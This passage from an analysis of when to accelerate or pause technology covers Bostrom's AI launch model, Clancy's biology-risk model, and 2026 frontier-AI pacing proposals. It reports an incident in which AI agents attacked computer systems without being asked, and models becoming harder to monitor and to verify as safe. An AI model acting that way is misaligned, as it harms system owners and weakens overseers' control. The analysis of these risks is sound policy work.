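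Testing can work better than a fixed pause. Developers would launch soon if the system kept passing and continue working on it if it kept failing. Testing helps only if they are able and willing to delay when the results are bad.

The advice depends on safety research speeding up when Bostrom expects it to, which nobody can check in advance. It also requires someone who can stop at the end of a race. Bostrom notes that any lead among AI developers is only a few months, so a company that paused alone would soon fall behind. A government or an international agreement could impose a longer pause, but he warns that a badly designed one could do more harm than good. Research might move to less careful countries, or computing power might build up during the pause and make progress more explosive afterwards. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, including the 2026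 proposals to slow frontier AI.

People alive today would choose different dates, because the old and the sick have less time to wait and people with hard lives have less to lose. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would usually make the best launch date earlier. A major advance in medicine would make it later. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, he thinks a 50-year wait might make sense, since most of them could expect to live through it.

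### Bostrom's critics

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom publishing this analysis while leaving future generations for later work. He calls the passage that limits the paper to existing people a "deniability clause". In his view, it lets Bostrom disown the conclusion when critics attack it, while readers, including people who run AI companies, take the conclusion as advice to hurry.

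Häggström also argues that the model misrepresents what existing people want. Many care about what happens after they die, and he expects that most would be appalled by an offer of a thousand years of life in exchange for even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030. He thinks developers should get the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent.

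Bostrom answered similar criticisms from other readers online. He said he would not defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics, but he thinks its implications are worth working out because it could be part of a more plausible view. He agreed that people care about their children, which favours waiting, but added that they also care about their parents, which favours hurrying. He said that a wish for humanity to survive belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he had planned to include but left out because the paper was already long. He accepted that people might quote the paper misleadingly.

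These answers defend the calculation better than the comparison with surgery. A failed operation kills the patient but not the patient's children and grandchildren, so the comparison works only if later generations do not count. Even a modest concern for them changes the result a good deal. One reader tried a version of the model in which people give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. In the case where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, they would wait about 22 years instead of nine, and the chance of disaster at launch would be 16% instead of 32%.

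Another critic noted that, in the simplest version of the model, a 90% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 90% of people. Killing nine people in ten would therefore count as an improvement if the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model only calculates the effect on average life expectancy and does not determine which risks are acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery might be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers were the same.

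Several readers also objected on factual grounds, arguing that medicine might slow ageing without superintelligence, or that people could preserve their brains in the hope that a later civilisation would revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would be a reason to launch later, though he noted that very few people have chosen to have their bodies frozen. Some readers also feared outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controlled the AI. The model leaves these outcomes out, and including them would make an early launch less attractive.

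### Ethics and facts

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, asks when to launch superintelligence to give humanity the best chance of survival. As in McAleese's estimates, waiting makes the launch safer but prolongs exposure to other dangers. The best time to launch is when the other dangers of waiting another year would cancel out the gain in survival odds from that year's safety research. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

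This has almost the same form as Bostrom's calculation, so we can change the ethics while keeping the facts the same, or the reverse. The table again starts with a 50% chance of disaster that falls by 5% a year. In the last two rows, a successful launch ends all other existential risk.

| Aim | Danger while waiting | Best wait | Chance of disaster at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest lives for people alive today | 2.5% a year chance of dying | 9 years | 32% |
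| Longest lives for people alive today, after medicine cuts the death rate by 90% | 0.25% a year chance of dying | 53 years | 3.3% |
| Best chance that humanity survives | 0.1% a year chance of existential catastrophe | 64 years | 1.9% |
| Best chance that humanity survives, in a more dangerous world | 0.5% a year chance of existential catastrophe | 34 years | 8.9% |

At today's death rate and a background existential risk of 0.1% a year, people who agree on every fact but differ in their ethics could disagree by 55 years about when to launch AI. Medicine that let people expect to live for centuries would nearly end that disagreement, because they would then have personal reasons to wait, but better evidence about AI would not. Other facts can matter as much as ethics. For example, raising the background risk from 0.1% to 0.5% a year brings the launch forward by 30 years for someone who cares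 only about humanity's survival.

Binder worries that people who mainly value their own survival will accept larger gambles than is best for humanity. If so, sharing safety techniques with them may not always reduce existential risk, because they may respond by launching sooner.

Bostrom himself once made the best-known argument for patience, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He argued that so many people could live in the future that even a very long delay would be worthwhile if it made existential catastrophe less likely. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* traces the present case for delaying AI to that essay, and disputes that existential risks carry an extraordinary moral weight that other risks do not.

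Whether to welcome faster discovery in general depends most on one's ethical views when the catastrophe is far off. If a speed-up moves the end of humanity from 300 years away to 290, probably nobody alive today loses, and many could gain from earlier cures. Someone who counts only existing people should welcome it, but someone who counts every generation equally has to weigh those gains against the ten years lost at the end. If the end moves from 30 years away to 20, most people alive today also lose a decade, and on either view it would take very large benefits in the meantime to make up for that. If the end date doesn't depend on the pace of discovery and life keeps getting better, people with either view can welcome the speed-up.

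## Applying the steps to faster biology

Faster research in biology would bring better medicine sooner, but it might also bring forward the day when a small group can engineer a virus deadlier than any in nature. Clancy built a model to compare these two effects for funders like his imagined philanthropist. He concentrates on biology because most of its basic advances still come from universities, which these funders can support with grants.

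### Pausing science for a year

The model compares the world as it is with one in which all science stops for a year and then resumes. This pause is the reverse of the lasting jump in technology described earlier. Clancy assumes that a year of science gained would be worth about as much as a year lost.

He starts with a parent whose child will arrive just as the danger begins. From then on, everyone has an additional chance d each year of dying from an engineered virus. A pause would delay this by a year. Without the pause, the child faces one more year of danger, and if the child dies, the grandchild will never exist, so the expected cost is 2d lifetimes. The grandchild is the first to benefit from the extra science. The parent should therefore let science continue if

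$$2d < x + y,$$

where x and y are the shares by which a year of science improves the grandchild's life through higher income and better health.

Clancy estimates that a pause would cut technology-driven growth from 1% to 0.75% for one year, leaving incomes permanently 0.25% lower. On his scale, a year of healthy life is worth 2 and a 0.25% rise in income is worth 0.0025, so x is about 0.125%. Life expectancy worldwide was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by about four months a year. He credits science with 56% of that rise, or about ten weeks a year, so y is about 0.26%. The break-even value of d is therefore roughly 0.2% a year.

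The full model covers everyone alive now or later and adds realistic delays. Clancy estimates that a discovery takes 20 years to become useful technology in rich countries and another 54 to reach the average person worldwide, so the benefits of this year's science arrive in 74 years. A weapon does not have to spread this way, because an epidemic that starts in one country soon reaches the others. Based on forecasts, he assumes the danger will begin in about 15 years.

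He also assumes a 2% chance each year that something, most likely advanced AI, changes the world so much that past trends no longer apply. This assumption works like a discount rate and weakens the case for science, because the danger has a 74% chance of arriving before such a change, while the benefits have only a 22% chance.

Once the danger begins, it lasts until the world changes in this way, which happens no sooner if biology speeds up. An extra year of science therefore adds a year of danger. (Clancy calls the dangerous period the time of perils, but he means only the biological danger.)

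### From forecasts to yearly risks

Clancy estimates the size of the danger using the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. About half of its roughly 170 participants were superforecasters, generalists with a good record of predicting near-term events. The rest were experts in particular risks. Participants made forecasts, debated them and revised them. The table shows the median final forecasts on whether a pathogen will kill more than 1% of humanity within five years.

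| Pathogen and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered, superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Engineered, biosecurity experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Natural, superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
| Natural, biosecurity experts | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

Some participants may have given low answers for 2100 because they expected AI to transform the world first. Clancy corrects for this using their answers to other questions, which imply some chance that by 2100 either AI will have transformed the economy or something other than an engineered pathogen will have ended humanity. That chance is 30% for the experts and 3.65% for the superforecasters. He assumes that no engineered pandemic can happen after either event, which raises the experts' estimate from 10.25% to 14.6% and the superforecasters' from 4% to 4.2%.

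He then converts these chances into yearly ones. If the chance over n years is P, the yearly chance is

$$q = 1-(1-P)^{1/n}.$$

The experts' answers imply a risk of 0.18% a year until 2030, 0.41% a year from then until 2050, and 0.13% a year afterwards. Clancy replaces this rise and fall with a single lasting jump, from 0.18% to 0.58% in 2037. The jump for superforecasters is from 0.04% to 0.08% in 2038.

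Leaving out the fall in risk after 2050 makes science look worse than the experts' answers justify. A constant risk of 0.58% a year from 2037 would give a 32% chance of an engineered pandemic by 2100, more than twice their adjusted forecast.

To estimate deaths from pandemics, Clancy assumes that those killing 1% to 10% of humanity kill 2% on average, and that worse ones short of extinction kill 20%. He estimates extinction risk separately, from forecasts of extinction by 2100.

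| Extra danger once the period begins | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that a given person dies (d) | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Expected deaths a year at today's population | 170,000 | 3.1 million |
| Yearly chance of human extinction | 0.00016% | 0.0229% |

The experts' figure for mortality is about 20 times the superforecasters', and their figure for extinction is about 140 times as high. Extinction makes up more than half of the experts' d, and without it the gap in mortality would be about eightfold. The two groups disagree about how often engineered pandemics will happen, and even more about the worst case. On Clancy's figures, the experts give an engineered pandemic that kills at least 1% of humanity a 3.9% chance of killing everyone, while the superforecasters give it a 0.2% chance.

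### Which forecasters to believe

Clancy thinks there is about a three in four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth, although he says he lacks the expertise to judge the biology.

Part of his evidence is that participants who were good at predicting each other's answers tended to see less danger. Among experts, the best fifth of predictors put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1.1%, and the worst fifth put it at 32%. The best predictors may have understood the opposing arguments better, but people with typical opinions also find it easier to guess what others think.

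He also suspects that the experts are pessimistic in general. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that something like an asteroid or a supervolcano will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, compared with 0.01% from the least worried third. The answers on biology fit this explanation less well. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that the two groups nearly agreed on the catastrophic risk from natural pathogens, with superforecasters at 1% and experts at 0.85%. If experts simply exaggerated every danger, they should have been well above the superforecasters there too. (They were above them on natural pandemics that kill 1%, as the first table shows.)

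There is little evidence of how well experts forecast biological risks. In a 2014 study, experts estimated the chances of biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. Their estimates add up to between 1.2 and 5.4 attacks, and only one seems to have happened. This suggests that they were somewhat pessimistic about small attacks, but it is little evidence about the chance of extinction. Also, only 14 biosecurity experts took part in the tournament.

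### The return on science without extinction

Clancy compares the average dollar spent on science with a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. In his preferred version of the model, where gains in life expectancy gradually slow, the dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good. The table divides this benefit into parts, and the health column includes gains that depend on health and income together.

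| Forecast used for d | Loss from earlier danger | Gain from income | Gain from health | Net return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No biological danger | 0 | 39 | 30 | 69 |
| Superforecasters (0.0021%) | −1 | 39 | 30 | 68 |
| Experts (0.0385%) | −18 | 39 | 27 | 48 |
| Break-even (0.13%) | −61 | 37 | 24 | 0 |

Even on the experts' figures, the benefits of science far outweigh the danger. The health gains alone are enough to outweigh it, so the conclusion doesn't depend on putting a high value on extra income for people who are already well off.

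A simpler version of the model, with steady population growth, gives a return of 331 with no danger and 239 on the experts' figures. These returns are several times higher than before, but the break-even is almost the same, at about 0.15%. Each life saved in this version leads to more descendants, whether better medicine or a delay in the danger saves it, so both sides of the comparison grow.

At today's population, a break-even of 0.13% means about 10.6 million deaths a year. That is slightly more than the world's excess deaths from Covid-19 in 2021, which Clancy uses for comparison.

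### How extinction reverses the verdict

These results count the people an extinction would kill and the lives that would have followed under current conditions. They leave out everything that might come after AI or some other upheaval transforms the world. To include it, we can express the benefit of science in time. On Clancy's preferred figures, a year of science is worth about 11 days of the whole world's present wellbeing, or about 8 days with the experts' mortality. If V is the value of that later future, in years like the present one, and $d_x$ is the yearly chance of extinction, an extra year of science is worthwhile on the experts' figures if roughly

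$$d_x V < 0.021 \text{ years},$$

which is 8 days. With a $d_x$ of 0.0229%, V has to be below about 95 years. The table gives Clancy's thresholds for each group.

| Forecast | Pause if the later future is worth more than (preferred version) | Pause if it is worth more than (simpler version) |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 19,000 years | 91,000 years |
| Experts | 95 years | 470 years |

(These thresholds are somewhat too low, because Clancy's formula treats the extra year of danger as immediate. If it comes in 15 years, there is about a one in four chance that the world has already changed by then. The thresholds for the preferred version become about 26,000 and 130 years.)

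Suppose the later future is worth 1,000 years like the present, as it would be if the hazard stayed at 0.1% a year and life never got better. A pause is then justified on the experts' forecasts but not on the superforecasters'. The same is true with a discount rate of 1.4%, which makes the future worth 95 years if incomes grow by 1% a year. Many economists use lower rates for the distant future, but the rate would have to be below about 0.05% to justify a pause on the superforecasters' figures.

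In this model, faster science is still not justified if we count only people alive today, although counting only them usually favours speed. Most of them will be dead in 74 years, when the benefits reach the average person, but many will still be alive when the danger begins. In rich countries, benefits could arrive after 20 years, so people there have more to gain. Earlier cures are a stronger reason for speed when the research is already close to producing a treatment.

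### When the danger starts and when it ends

The start date has little effect on the mortality results. If the danger begins next year unless science pauses, the return in the simpler version falls from 239 to 227 using the experts' figures and barely changes using the superforecasters'.

It matters much more whether a pause can delay the danger at all. The necessary discoveries may already be in published papers, needing only AI to make them usable. If so, pausing basic science would give up its benefits without preventing any harm. In this case, Clancy finds that science is worthwhile at any level of danger short of certain death, with a return of 305 on the experts' figures. If the experts are right about the danger, he thinks there is an even chance that a pause would already be too late to delay it.

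Better science could also make the dangerous period safer. Clancy assumes that a year of scientific progress reduces the danger by 0.26%, about as much as it reduces ordinary mortality. This raises the break-even in the simpler version from 0.15% to 0.18%. It helps much less with extinction. At a 2% yearly chance of transformation, the dangerous period lasts 50 years on average, so an extra year makes it about 2% longer. To offset that, science would have to cut the yearly risk of extinction by about 2%, nearly eight times the reduction Clancy assumes.

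He offers another reason to think that faster science favours defence. Governments and large companies can afford new technology before small groups can, and most people who want to cause mass death work in small groups. Suppose technological capabilities grow by 2% a year and small groups get them 20 years late. Large organisations then have about 1.5 times as many capabilities as small groups, or 2.2 times as many if growth doubles to 4%. AI could weaken this advantage. If it gave small groups half of the capabilities they lack, the same doubling would raise the ratio only from 1.2 to 1.4. Having more capabilities also may not help defenders if a single cheap one is enough for an attack.

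The most hopeful possibility is that science ends the danger. Clancy points out that research funding tends to go toward major causes of death and shifts quickly in a crisis. The American institute for infectious diseases received large budget increases after AIDS appeared and again when officials feared bioterrorism. From mid-2020, about one in twenty new academic papers concerned Covid-19. The experts in the tournament also expected the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic to fall by almost 70% after 2050, even excluding the effects of AI.

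Clancy argues that faster science shortens the dangerous period if both its start and its end depend on science. This is true if the increase in speed lasts. But an extra year of science gained before the danger begins makes both dates a year earlier and does not change the period's length. The table uses the experts' estimate of extinction risk and a hypothetical dangerous period from year 15 to year 65.

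| Change | Danger begins | Danger ends | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 15 | Year 65 | 1.14% |
| One extra year of science, end date fixed | Year 14 | Year 65 | 1.16% |
| One extra year of science, both dates move | Year 14 | Year 64 | 1.14% |
| Science goes 10% faster for good, end date fixed | Year 13.6 | Year 65 | 1.17% |
| Science goes 10% faster for good, both dates move | Year 13.6 | Year 59.1 | 1.03% |

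The deciding step for biology is therefore to identify what does not speed up along with the science. Faster science is worthwhile if extinction is unlikely enough to ignore, even when the date the danger ends is fixed. If extinction is a serious possibility, the answer depends on whether faster biology also brings forward the defences that end the danger.

Clancy estimates only about a 6% chance that the experts are right, that a pause could still delay the danger, and that faster science cannot reduce it. He does not draw an overall verdict from this because he distrusts models so far from historical experience. Even at 6%, a year of science raises expected extinction risk by about 0.0015%, which outweighs the benefits if the later future is worth more than about 2,000 years like the present. On his estimates, however, it is just as likely that the experts are right and faster science would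 reduce the danger, which could make the benefits outweigh the risk again.

He concludes that funders should pursue faster science and lower risk as separate goals, and should worry about conflict between the two only in unusually dangerous areas, such as experiments that make viruses more harmful. This amounts to selective acceleration, which works only if funders can recognise those areas in advance.

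### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer forecasts support the result on mortality. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if large language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

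The tournament's questions covered pandemics at least 800 times as deadly, so the two sets of answers are not directly comparable. But the average epidemic would have to kill about 880 million people for the increase from 0.3% to 1.5% to reach Clancy's break-even.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a risk model from the research organisation GovAI, reaches a similar result. If AI enabled many more science graduates to make and use a dangerous pathogen, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1%. In the model, this increase adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, about one nine-hundredth of Clancy's break-even.

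Both figures link the increase in danger to AI, not to new discoveries in biology. If that is right, pausing basic science is more likely to come too late to help. However, neither figure settles the question of extinction.

Test scores don't directly measure how much AI helps an untrained person in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks, half of them could use the internet and the best language models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters, while the other half had only the internet. Both groups worked on practical tasks requiring skills that have both peaceful and harmful uses.

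In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further before failing. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

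The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from those models on beginners, but it cannot rule out a moderate one. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and materials and kept the tasks separate, so finishing them does not show that someone could carry out a whole project alone. However, people might do better with newer models, since those in the trial were more than a year old by October 2026. More practised users might also do better, and the results for beginners may not apply to trained biologists, who can spot an AI system's mistakes.

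Experts and superforecasters had expected AI to help much more, predicting completion rates of 27% with it and 12% without. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the two groups' forecasts of biological risk moved noticeably closer together once they saw the results and each other's answers. In the 2022 tournament, the groups had still been far apart on engineered pathogens after months of debate. New experiments may therefore narrow some of the disagreement that Clancy had to work around, though a trial of practical skills cannot show how likely a pandemic is to kill everyone.

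Recent evidence gives less reason to expect protections to keep pace. CGSR (2026), the summary of a biosecurity workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, says the United States has stood down several biosecurity institutions, including the central coordinating office at the White House, and withdrawn from the World Health Organization. It reports that many experts now consider the country more vulnerable to biological threats than ever. If the danger ends only when institutions act, faster biology would lengthen the dangerous period by starting it sooner without ending it sooner.

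## Applying the steps to frontier AI in 2026

A few companies build most frontier AI, the leading AI systems, so slowing AI is easier to imagine than slowing biology. Dario Amodei, the head of one of those companies, proposed slowing it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), for two reasons. First, AI systems now help to build their successors, which has made progress drastically faster since about the summer. Second, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could do catastrophic damage.

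Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He claims that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong", if developers spent that time on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He gives no figure for the reduction. His plan has three steps. The first, which Anthropic has committed to, is to have outside evaluators work inside each company. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and the third is to attempt a global agreement.

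On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but wants AI companies to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous stretch safely. He outlines a law with five elements, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes in detail. Companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, submit to outside tests and audits, and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. The government could block training or deployment if a model reached a given level of capability without matching safeguards.

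Anthropic has voluntarily started some of this. According to Mynavi News, it postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January 2027, moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and is moving more than a hundred others. It will also try a 14-day version of the waiting period.

OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day. It wants to limit how much smarter than people AI may become, and to loosen the limits as confidence in safety grows (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). Meanwhile, companies keep releasing new models. In early December, Mowshowitz named OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model in *AI #197*.

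### How much time the proposals would buy

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, replied a day after Amodei's second essay with *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He welcomes most of the proposals but thinks they fall far short. In his view, making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so it would probably also take an international deal. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate one.

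The Project used its model of AI progress to estimate how much time the waiting periods would gain. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Wait before a new model can help improve the next | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
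|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 in the middle columns) | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The delay to superintelligence is longer than the wait, probably because the rule holds back each new AI model in turn. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is still much less than a year because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of estimates agree, but this is weak confirmation because both use the same forecasting model. Lifland also stresses that his figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and that they generously assume the wait applies to every small improvement.

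If these estimates are roughly right, Amodei's waiting period would not by itself provide the year or two that he says would greatly reduce the risk. The authority in his proposal could extend the period, and the power to block dangerous models might add more time. The amount would depend on how strictly officials used that power.

### How much of the danger comes from the transition

Slowing down would be pointless if AI worked like Jones's roulette, where each advance is equally dangerous at any speed. Amodei rejects this picture, saying it was wrong to think of building AI as rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He says the risk depends on how carefully developers train a system, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks they can make the risks very small with the right choices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the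 Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

Losing control of a new system is a transition risk, but there may be many transitions. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, examines the costs and benefits of slowing down in more depth than either company. He doubts that one long pause could solve the problem for good, and prefers rules that require developers to show that each new level of capability is safe before they build it. If he is right, AI is more like the earlier example of ten risky inventions than a single launch. In that case, slower progress lowers the total risk only if developers use the time between advances to make the next one safer.

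Other dangers from AI are closer to state risks. A model that can help someone attack computer networks or make a biological weapon remains dangerous until defences improve or its owners restrict it. People could keep using today's models even if companies stopped building stronger ones, a point made on the 80,000 Hours podcast. A halt would therefore leave this danger in place, but the danger would stop growing and defenders would have time to catch up.

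Faster progress could reduce these dangers if better AI favours defenders. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against careless or malicious AI. So the case for slowing down is stronger for someone who fears losing control of a future system than for someone who mainly fears what people will do with current ones.

### Whether safety work keeps pace

Delaying AI progress by a year helps if safety research needs time. If safety research advances only as AI becomes more capable, the delay halts it too.

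Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for such behaviour would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks today's models can provide almost endless insight. On this view, a later pause is worth much more than an early one, which wastes time. Bostrom's 2026 model led to similar advice, to move quickly and then pause once a system is ready to test.

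AI can also do some of the safety research. Carlsmith considers this very important because human safety researchers are scarce and slow, but he adds that the amount of time available would still matter even if AI systems did all the work. AI also speeds up the research that makes models more capable. If it makes that research ten times as fast but safety research only three times as fast, developers reach each new level of capability having done 30% as much safety work as they would have without AI's help. To keep the amount the same, safety research would also have to become ten times as fast.

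Safety research may gain less. AI seems to improve fastest at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making a program run faster. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a forum post, argues that AI will improve more slowly at judging whether a measured gain reflects anything real. Much safety research consists of this kind of judgement, since a model can score well on a safety test without being safe.

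The same difficulty could slow AI progress in general. In ronbodkin's model, it pushes the arrival of AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all office work from June 2027 to February 2029. This 20-month delay is about as much time as Amodei hopes to gain, and it would happen without anyone agreeing to slow down. The AI Futures Project does not assume this slowdown, and its median forecast for such a system is July 2027. If that forecast is right, a one-year delay starting in January 2027 would triple the time left to prepare.

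The clearest evidence that safety is falling behind comes from OpenAI. The company says its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, and 80,000 Hours reports that outside testers could not tell whether its model Astra was safe. This is also a bad sign for automated safety research, because people have to trust the systems that do it. Lifland has considered the companies' plans for such research and still doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align a superintelligence.

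The evidence suggests that better AI helps safety research, but that safety research does not automatically keep up. Both would be true if developers had excellent systems but too little time to study them. None of this evidence measures how much risk a year of research removes.

Anthropic designed its waiting period for that situation. According to Mynavi News, during the 14 days, once the company has confirmed that a new model is safe to use internally, it will use the model for safety and security research but not to make the next model more capable. Safety researchers therefore have a better tool than capabilities researchers for two weeks. This is selective acceleration within one company, and its value does not depend only on how much it delays superintelligence.

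### What a year's delay has to achieve

Other dangers continue while developers prepare. Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% chance each year of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. That is roughly 10% over a century, somewhat more than Ord's estimate of about 6%.

To find the break-even, suppose that launching a superintelligence today would carry a chance p of existential catastrophe, and that a successful launch would end every other existential risk. A year's preparation lowers p by an amount d, but humanity has to survive the year first, with a chance h of perishing from something else. Everyone waits, and the year has no other effects. Waiting and launching give the same chance of survival if

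$$(1-h)(1-p+d) = 1-p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = \frac{h\,(1-p)}{1-h}.$$

If p is 20% and h is 0.1%, the break-even reduction d is 0.08 percentage points, so waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from 20% to below 19.92%. McAleese roughly guesses that a year of safety research removes one percentage point, which is about 12 times the break-even reduction.

| Chance of catastrophe if developers launch today | Break-even if other dangers are 0.1% a year | Break-even if other dangers are 0.5% a year |
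|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 points (a tenth of the risk) | 0.50 points (half of the risk) |
| 20% | 0.08 points (1/250 of the risk) | 0.40 points (1/50 of the risk) |
| 50% | 0.05 points (1/1,000 of the risk) | 0.25 points (1/200 of the risk) |

Almost any progress justifies a year's delay when the launch is very dangerous, but once the risk is down to 1%, a year's delay must remove at least a tenth of that risk to be justified. Carlsmith criticises advocates of restraint who would continue restraint at risks of 1% or less without asking how fast the risk is still falling. The first row supports his criticism.

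The result changes if we count only the lives of people alive today. Carlsmith uses a death rate of 0.75% a year, from about 60 million deaths among eight billion people. If a successful launch ended all of these deaths, the break-even at a 20% risk would be 0.6 percentage points. He thinks Bostrom's figure of 2.5% a year is too high. Bostrom derived it from average remaining life, while Carlsmith's figure is the share of people who now die each year, which is low because much of the world's population is young. Carlsmith's figure is the better guide for a delay of a year or two.

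On simple versions of these models, Carlsmith thinks a delay of at least a few years, and perhaps many more, would probably be worthwhile. He is less sure of this if the other dangers grow during the delay, for example because existing AI makes biological weapons easier to build. AI tools too weak to threaten humanity might also reduce those dangers, which would make waiting safer.

The break-even also helps explain how Amodei and Lifland can both want to slow down but disagree so much about how long to wait. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and each year of preparation removes a tenth of what remains. The first year removes two points, 25 times the break-even, so it is clearly worthwhile. But the risk is still 16.2% after two years and takes about 28 years to fall to 1%. If each year instead removed half of the remaining risk, it would fall to 5% after two years and 1% after a little over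 four. Amodei's claim that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk requires something like the faster rate, and neither he nor Lifland has evidence that settles which rate is closer to the truth.

### Who else advances meanwhile

The break-even is so low partly because everyone waits. If one developer waits alone, a rival may launch first. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a rival launch during the year, that the rival's launch carries a 30% risk instead of 20%, and that the first successful launch ends the danger from everyone else. The break-even then rises from 0.08 to 1.2 percentage points. If the chance of a rival launch is 50%, the break-even is about 10 points, so a year's preparation would have to halve the risk from the developer's own launch.

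The harm comes from the rival being less careful. If its launch carried the same 20% risk, a 10% chance of losing the race would raise the break-even only to 0.09 points. (This counts only survival, and says nothing about who would control the AI afterwards.)

A company that slows down alone also risks falling behind by more than the length of its pause. 80,000 Hours notes that a month's pause now sets OpenAI back about a month. If a rival had fully automated its research, it might do in that month what would take several months at today's speed. Competition may then make a company less willing to slow down just as the danger grows. OpenAI's safety rules already allow it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

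National laws could solve this problem within one country. It is harder to solve with China, but the American lead is less fragile than it looks. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans. They learn from American models, published ideas and proven methods, so they would have less to learn from if American developers slowed down. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

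That reasoning supports a modest slowdown better than a long one. Once Chinese developers had caught up, they could continue on their own, though more slowly. Mowshowitz doubts that they would push much further, but a delay of many years would give them a long time to try. A country with a large enough lead can slow down by a few months without an agreement, but Lifland's delay of many years requires one.

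Carlsmith thinks the two countries' interests make such an agreement less hopeless than people assume. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if America builds superintelligence first, 60% if China does, and 10% if both go slowly. If China races, America has reason to race too. But if China goes slowly, racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, and winning may not be worth that. Each side therefore wants to slow down if it believes the other will. Cooperation fails if either government does not believe in the danger or thinks the other is cheating.

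Cheating is a serious problem because research on better methods is easy to hide, even though governments can watch large data centres and the few companies that supply advanced chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continued while the leading developers paused, a group with a tenth of their computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. This progress might slow during a pause, since fewer people would be working on AI and they would have less computing power for experiments. Carlsmith guesses that a broad coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but not for decades.

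An agreement that lets development continue safely may be harder to reach than one that stops it. International inspectors would need to see a company's methods to judge whether its next system was safe, and Carlsmith expects countries would not trust inspectors from a rival power with these methods. If the methods leaked, hidden projects would also advance faster, and the agreement would not last as long.

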